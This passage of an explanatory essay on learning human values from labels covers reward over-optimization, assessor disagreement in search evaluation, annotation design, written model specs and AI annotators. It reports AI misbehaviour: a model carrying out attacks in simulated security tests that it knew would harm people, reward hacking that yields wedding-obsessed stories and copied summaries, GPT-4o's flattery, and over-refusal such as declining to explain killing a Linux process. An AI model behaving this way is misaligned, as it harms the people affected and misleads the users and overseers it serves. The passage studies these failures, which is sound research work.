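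When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which value a user held and asked which option the user would pick, the models were highly accurate, so they had the relevant concepts. They had difficulty inferring the value from a pattern of choices. This complicates the idea that a few labels are enough to point a pretrained model at the right concept, since these models had the right concept but the examples led them to a different one.

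Human participants matched a stated value to the right option 91% of the time, which shows that the options expressed the values clearly. But they had been told the value, so the 91% doesn't measure how well people would do on the models' task, and people might also be misled by a style that never varies. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the design as a worst case. In real choices, values and styles are only partly linked, and a few exceptions could be enough to separate them. The results also varied a lot between values, with the models following tradition in 51% of cases.

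All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may do better. But the larger models in the experiment did slightly worse overall than the smaller ones, so these results give no sign that size alone would solve the problem.

### Knowing and acting

A model may learn the right value and still not act on it. The clearest recent evidence comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In simulated re-runs of a security test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

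Still, the model may not have known at the time that it was doing harm. During the attack, it often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It may judge more carefully when asked a direct question than during a long task. This distinction makes little difference to anyone affected by the attack. A developer who tested only the model's answers to ethical questions would have overestimated how well it behaves.

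However, training models on pairs of answers that express a chosen value did move them toward that value in the conflicts that Liu and colleagues constructed. Labels can therefore influence what a system does, even though a system that gives good answers about values may not act on them. Neither result shows whether this influence would survive in a system that was searching hard for ways to get a high score.

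### When a classifier becomes the target

A classifier that labels existing examples accurately can still be misleading when a system uses it as a goal. Soares attributes this to what the score leaves out. If a system maximizes the number of smiling, human-shaped objects, its score does not depend on their size. A figure one hundredth as tall needs only a millionth of the material, so the same material makes a million times as many. The classifier worked before anyone tried to maximize its output because almost every smiling, human-shaped object that people had ever seen was a person of ordinary size.

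Even programs much simpler than any superintelligence can meet a goal in a way their designers did not foresee. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and error, to design an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. Its output met the goal, but the researchers had not considered that the circuit might pick up an oscillation instead of producing one.

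Ziegler and colleagues provide a case with sentiment labels. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to recognize positive ones, then used its output as the reward for a language model that continued passages from novels. The classifier had learned the tone of product reviews, and the reward now encouraged GPT-2 to produce whatever text the classifier was most confident about. Without a further constraint, they write, this would have led to incoherent text. They therefore charged the model for moving away from its original way of writing:

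reward = r − β ln(π/ρ).

Here r is the classifier's score for a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original language model gave it, and π is the probability that the trained model gives it. β scales the penalty. If training makes a continuation ten times as likely, the penalty is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β.

A model does best under this formula by giving each continuation a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β). For example, suppose the original model continues a story with something neutral 69.9% of the time, an ordinary happy event 30% of the time, and a wedding 0.1% of the time. The classifier scores these continuations 0, 4 and 8.

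| Price of change (β) | Neutral | Happy event | Wedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.9% | 30.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 74.6% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 81.7% | 14.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 9.1% | 90.8% |

When the penalty for departing from the original model is high, training makes the stories more cheerful, as intended. When the penalty is low, nearly all of them end in a wedding. An accuracy test of the classifier would not reveal this problem, because it correctly labels both kinds of continuation as positive. Its score is the logarithm of the odds that a text is positive, so a cheerful continuation that scores 4 has a probability of about 98.2%, and a wedding that scores 8 has a probability of about 99.97%. The wedding's higher score means only that it is more likely to be positive, but training rewards it as if it were twice as good.

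Something very similar reportedly happened at OpenAI. Researchers accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The transitions usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. This is an anecdote without measurements, and it doesn't establish why the model settled on weddings. One plausible explanation is that the sentiment classifier was more confident that weddings were positive than it was about other happy events.

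Labels collected for the task itself worked better than the borrowed classifier. By 77% to 23%, human judges preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons of story continuations to the one trained on the review classifier. The classifier had learned from far more examples, but they were product reviews, and praising a product differs from writing a cheerful passage in a novel.

The judges came from the same labeling company as the people who supplied the comparisons, so their verdict may partly reflect shared habits. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it can't show that the labels capture what the researchers care about. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing the most positive of four continuations, but with the company's annotators 38% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%.

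Training on direct human labels can still go wrong. In a second task, models trained on 60,000 comparisons of summaries learned to copy whole sentences from the articles. The instructions told annotators to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are seldom inaccurate. Some annotators may also have looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check a summary, in which case the labels captured that shortcut along with their opinion of a good summary. Annotators preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of each article.

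### Over-optimized reward models

In RLHF the reward model takes the place of the sentiment classifier, and the same thing can happen. The scores keep rising after the answers have stopped improving, which researchers call over-optimization. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a way to measure it with two reward models. The assistant trains against only one of them, and researchers use both to score its answers as it moves further from the original model. If only the scores from the reward model used in training keep rising, the assistant is exploiting mistakes peculiar to that model.

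The lecture lists habits of early chatbots that it associates with over-optimization, including stock phrases, repetition, hedging and excessive apology. One well-known failure was refusing to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which just means stopping a program. In an extreme case, a model output the word "Javascript" over and over. No annotator wanted that, but a reward model's scores may have little to do with what annotators want when the text is unlike anything in its training data.

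Ziegler and colleagues reduced this problem in their summarization task by collecting new human comparisons as the model changed, so the reward model could learn about the text the system was currently producing. Annotators preferred the resulting summaries 71% of the time to those of a model whose reward came only from comparisons of the original model's output. New comparisons don't help if the annotators like something they would reject on reflection, and a second reward model trained on similar people's choices wouldn't reveal this either.

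OpenAI ran into this in April 2025, when users complained that an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had made it absurdly flattering. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company blamed too much training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened the influence of its other reward models. Some testers had found the new model slightly "off" before the release. But they had been told to concentrate on tone and style, and users who compared it with the old version responded well, so OpenAI released it.

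A thumbs-up for one flattering reply doesn't mean that the user wants an assistant that flatters them every day, even if the label is honest and the reward model predicts it accurately. Here, the people the assistant was supposed to serve rated answers to their own questions, and nothing suggests that they misreported what they liked. The reward model's predictions may also have been accurate.

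## What does labeling practice teach about asking people what they want from AI?

ChatGPT's thumbs-up button let users say whether they liked one reply. OpenAI would have learned something different by asking them whether they wanted an assistant that often flattered them. Researchers in other fields have spent decades working out how far to trust people's judgments and how to ask for them. Some of the longest experience comes from testing search engines.

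### Search engines and disagreeing judges

Researchers compare search engines using a fixed set of documents, a list of topics, and labels showing which documents are relevant to each topic. At TREC, a series of workshops run by the US standards agency NIST, one assessor usually judges all the documents for a topic. Another assessor might have judged different documents relevant, and that could have changed which search engine won.

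Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, measured how much assessors agree about which documents are relevant to a topic. For each of 48 topics, the original assessor and two others judged documents independently. One measure of agreement between two assessors is overlap, the number of documents both called relevant divided by the number at least one did. The overlap with the original assessor was 0.42 for one set of new judgments and 0.49 for the other.

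Even these figures are too high, according to *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012). The new assessors saw about 91% of the documents that the original assessor accepted but only 14% of those the original assessor rejected, so they had few chances to accept a rejected document. The estimated overlaps for all the candidate documents are about 0.30 and 0.35.

Voorhees then ranked the search systems using different combinations of the judgments. To compare two rankings, she used Kendall's tau:

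τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite order).

NIST's *Consistency* reports an average Kendall's τ of 0.938 between rankings, where 1 means the rankings are identical. This means about 3% of pairs changed places, or roughly 16 of the 528 possible pairs of the 33 systems.

NIST's *Why Is Relative Effectiveness Stable?* gives two reasons. Each system's score is an average over many topics, and most topics have a core of documents that all assessors accept as relevant and that search systems tend to rank first.

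Suppose system X beats system Y by 0.05 on every topic, and changing the assessor shifts the difference on each topic by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.10. On a single topic, the new assessor would reverse the ranking about 31% of the time. Over 48 topics, the standard deviation of the average shift is only 0.10/√48 ≈ 0.014, so a reversal is very unlikely. But if the new assessors all like something Y does, and this shifts every topic by 0.06 in Y's favor, Y will win no matter how many topics there are.

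Voorhees warns in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that a single system's absolute score changes with the assessor and isn't meaningful by itself. A company can therefore conclude that system X is better than system Y, but not that X finds 70% of what people need. Rankings are also less reliable when people do much of the searching themselves. In a TREC exercise on legal documents, correcting the assessors' errors changed the relative scores a lot.

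Parry, Fröbe and colleagues repeated Voorhees's study in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), using a newer collection with 43 short Bing queries and no description of what each user wanted. Eight search researchers graded passages on a four-point scale. Their chance-corrected agreement with the original assessors was only 0.11 to 0.19, yet the system rankings based on their grades still correlated with the original rankings at a Kendall's τ of about 0.88 to 0.90.

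Many of the disagreements came from ambiguous queries. "Dog day afternoon meaning" could be about a phrase or a film. For a query about speech disorders in cerebral palsy, one judge imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect, while the other imagined someone in medicine who needed only the specific types. The two graded passages differently because they had different users in mind, so their disagreement isn't evidence that they held different values.

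Some of the newest systems were exceptions to this stability. Rankers based on GPT-4o fell significantly when they reordered the results of a simple keyword search. Parry and colleagues also treated their own judges as search engines and scored them against the original labels. The judges scored 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best systems score 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 might only have learned the original assessors' particular opinions.

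Voorhees had suggested a similar limit for older collections. A system that finds 65% of the relevant documents, with 65% of its results being relevant, matches an assessor about as well as another person would. But Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, note that document review systems that use a person's feedback have done considerably better. One possible reason is that the feedback lets the system learn that person's standard, which a second assessor never sees.

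Annotators who disagree about individual answers may therefore still reliably judge which of two AI assistants is better on average. This does little for the person who wanted the film and got the phrase. And if most annotators enjoy flattery, the flattering assistant will keep winning no matter how many annotators the developer asks.

### The question on the screen

Voorhees changed the assessors but kept the question the same. Survey researchers have long studied how a question's wording affects the answers. For example, people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them.

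*Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) applies survey research to labeling. To answer a question well, a person has to understand it, recall what is relevant, form a judgment, and fit the judgment to one of the available answers. Many people take shortcuts, such as choosing the first answer that seems good enough. Survey respondents also tend to skip definitions of words they think they already know, and labelers seem likely to do the same with a word like "offensive".

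Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested how much screen layout affects the labels people give. They randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts and collected three labels per layout for each of 3,000 tweets. Everyone saw the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language.

| Layout | "Offensive" | "Hate speech" |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
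| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Because of the random assignment, the five groups probably held much the same values on average. A researcher who compared the first and fourth datasets without knowing about the layouts might have concluded that one group was more tolerant of hate speech.

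The experiment doesn't show which layout is best, because there were no correct answers to check the labels against. People who saw both questions at once may have ticked one box and moved on without considering the other. But survey respondents tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions, so the separate screens may have produced too many labels.

Question order also mattered. In both comparisons in the table, annotators found more hate speech when asked about it first. The same happened in an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues cite, where the figures were 46.6% when the question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Fatigue may have contributed when annotators went through all their tweets twice. In another study, annotators flagged fewer tweets as they went on. A very hateful post might also make the next one seem mild. Developers can show each annotator the items in a different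 random order, which spreads such effects across the items but doesn't remove them.

The effect on trained models was smaller. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on each set of labels and tested it on labels from all five layouts. For offensive language, the model trained on the one-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. For hate speech, the one-screen model ranked fourth on balanced accuracy and first on another measure. Models did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so they apparently learned little that was specific to one layout.

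In an experiment that Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe, half of the annotators had a "don't know" button, but fewer than 3% chose it, and the distribution of labels didn't change. The option therefore seems harmless, but if many annotators lack opinions, few of them will admit it this way. Repeating some questions later is still the better way to check whether people have an opinion.

Survey organizations may spend months testing whether people understand their questions as intended. Eckman (2025) recommends testing labeling instructions too, and writing them at an eighth-grade reading level. The reading-level advice comes from surveys, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter knew of no research on whether it improves labels. The case for testing is stronger, because interviewing a few annotators could reveal that half of them understood the question differently than intended.

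### From labels to written rules

Even a well-designed comparison records only which answer the annotator preferred. A developer can instead write down how a model should behave and why, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A good answer provides the plan, and a bad one insists that the user first think about the ethics of the business. An annotator might prefer the good answer, but perhaps only because it was better organized. Under the Spec, it is better because the assistant should assume good intentions and not be judgmental. The same principle covers a casino or a distillery, even if nobody has labeled an answer about either.

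Written rules can also settle conflicts. The Spec gives every rule and instruction a level of authority. The assistant should generally insult a user who asks it to "roast" them, because the rule against abuse is a default that users can override, but it should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because users cannot override that limit. To teach these priorities with labels alone, a developer would need comparisons that put many rules and requests in conflict, and the model would still have to infer the order of priority.

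If the company has written down its values, nobody needs to recover them from labels. But a model that follows the Spec is not the kind of value learner Dewey described. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow the Spec and the instructions of developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI argues that training a model to obey only instructions that are good for society would make the company a judge of morality on a very broad scale. Critics could answer that OpenAI already judges many moral questions when it decides which rules users can't override.

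OpenAI also argues that a model couldn't work everything out from "be helpful and safe", however intelligent it was. Intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there are right answers, but it doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. People also need more than the phrase "helpful and safe" to debate where the limits should be.

Applying the rules raises problems of interpretation again. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings to fill the gaps. The Spec therefore includes short examples of difficult borderline cases, usually with one answer that complies and one that doesn't. These examples are also labels, though they are few and public. OpenAI also revises rules when it finds that two reasonable readings lead to different behavior.

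OpenAI acknowledges that a model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Outsiders have trouble tracing such failures. Lambert points out that the links among a company's written rules, its training data and its model's behavior remain largely unaudited. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of test scenarios based on the Spec. These test whether the finished model follows the rules, but they don't show how annotators or AI judges applied the rules during training.

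### Asking the public about the rules

OpenAI has also asked outsiders whether they agree with its rules. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed five to twenty requests on which the ideal behavior is debatable, ranked four possible answers to each request, and explained their rankings.

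OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec, which the participants hadn't read. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, as comparisons of rankings often do, random rankings would agree 50% of the time. The ranking model had also learned from human preferences during its earlier training, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement might have appeared without the Spec, and OpenAI could find out how much by having the same model rank the answers without it. Another model might also interpret the Spec differently. For example, the Spec says that the assistant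 should generally fulfill requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which OpenAI admits could lead to several different rankings.

People may also prefer an answer without supporting a rule that allows it. A participant may like an explicit love story but oppose allowing such stories by default after considering that children use the same assistant. Someone may find one persuasive political message harmless but object to a system that writes a million of them, each for a particular voter. OpenAI acknowledges both problems. People judge the same meal differently when they know a school's rule about food, so they may also rank answers differently after reading the rule that their ranking might change.

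OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into proposals for new rules. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the assistant to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but it can handle many more participants.

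After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Asking them would be an inexpensive improvement, and OpenAI says that going back to people is the only way to get the ground truth. The exercise focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future work, so the people whose values differed most from the rest probably had the least influence on the rules. The choice of participants also matters, as it does in jury learning, and this group included only people who could read English.

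### AI systems as annotators

OpenAI used a model to rank answers, which is an annotator's job. How well AI systems match human labels depends heavily on the task. In Parry and colleagues' study, the best search systems based on language models matched the original assessors about as well as other people did. Language models were somewhat better than strangers at identifying the emotions people said their own posts expressed.

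Models do much worse at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. An AI model wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points.

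The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Sixty percent is about 55 pairs, and someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Since this was the best of many models, its small lead over chance may be partly luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. Almost all the models fell within two standard deviations of chance, and 92 pairs are too few to say much about which models are better.

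These results don't prove that the models have worse judgment, because nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which were worthwhile. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that the researchers seemed to spend only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The researchers and the model might have chosen differently with more effort. But a developer who wants to know what these researchers prefer can't yet get the answer from a model.

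The human scores also improved with discussion. Agreement between researchers was 53% before they talked, and 68% afterwards among those who reported strong confidence. Restricting the test to pairs with large differences in score raised agreement further. Pressure to agree with one's partner can't be the whole explanation, since Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two people in the other discussion pair. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others happened because someone had misread a proposal. A few minutes of conversation can correct a misreading, while adding more votes would only reduce its effect on the result.

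### Cost, consistency and the chance to object

Cost is the simplest argument for AI annotators. Lambert says a typical contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, and much of the first batches is thrown away while the company and its vendor work out what they want. With an AI annotator, the company can change a rule and relabel everything, and the system doesn't get tired after labeling fifty tweets.

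Consistency is useful only if the labels are good. A thousand labels from one model may all contain the same mistake. AI annotators can also be sensitive to wording. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes that when a model is told to answer as a particular kind of person, its answers depend heavily on the prompt. It also found that as few as 100 human responses, about 1% of a full survey, could reduce the bias in estimates from AI-simulated answers to 5% or less.

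For example, suppose a model predicts that 70% of a large population would support a rule. A researcher asks 100 of these people. The model predicted that 68 of them would support the rule, but only 58 do. The model's estimate was 10 points too high for this group, so the researcher lowers the overall estimate to 60%.

The model improves the estimate only if it predicts individuals' answers accurately enough. If it was wrong about 14 of the 100 people, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, compared with 4.9 from the 100 human answers alone. If it was wrong about 30, the standard error is about 5.4, so the researcher would do better without the model. The correction also fixes only the average and doesn't identify which of the model's other answers are wrong, so a developer who trains on those answers will train on the errors too.

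Many companies could have a model suggest labels and a person approve them. This is faster, but Eckman, Plank and Kreuter warn that annotators may trust the suggestions too much. Survey respondents who are shown their answer from a previous year similarly tend to say that it still applies. A dataset can therefore list a human annotator for every label and still mostly contain a model's judgments.

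The strongest objection to replacing annotators is that it could leave fewer people able to challenge a judgment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* argues that the shift to synthetic data and AI judges could close off other ways of contesting the values in AI systems. For example, GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback without a separate score for safety. A person doing that work might have asked why safety was missing, or commented on a dangerous answer that scored well on everything else. Annotators who dissent, like the two who accepted a reclaimed slur, also leave a record in the data unless someone discards their votes.

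This argument points to a possible loss but doesn't measure it. The annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia had little power to dispute their clients' definitions, and companies rarely publish the instructions they give such workers. If an AI judge applies a public rule, outsiders can at least read the rule and object to it. But they would also need to see how the judge applied it and have somewhere to take a complaint.

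In TREC's exercise on legal documents, participants could appeal an assessor's label, and a "topic authority" made the final decision. Companies could let users and annotators appeal an AI judge's labels in the same way. An appeal can readily correct a misreading of a document, but to settle a dispute about how an assistant should discuss politics, people would first have to agree on who the authority should be.
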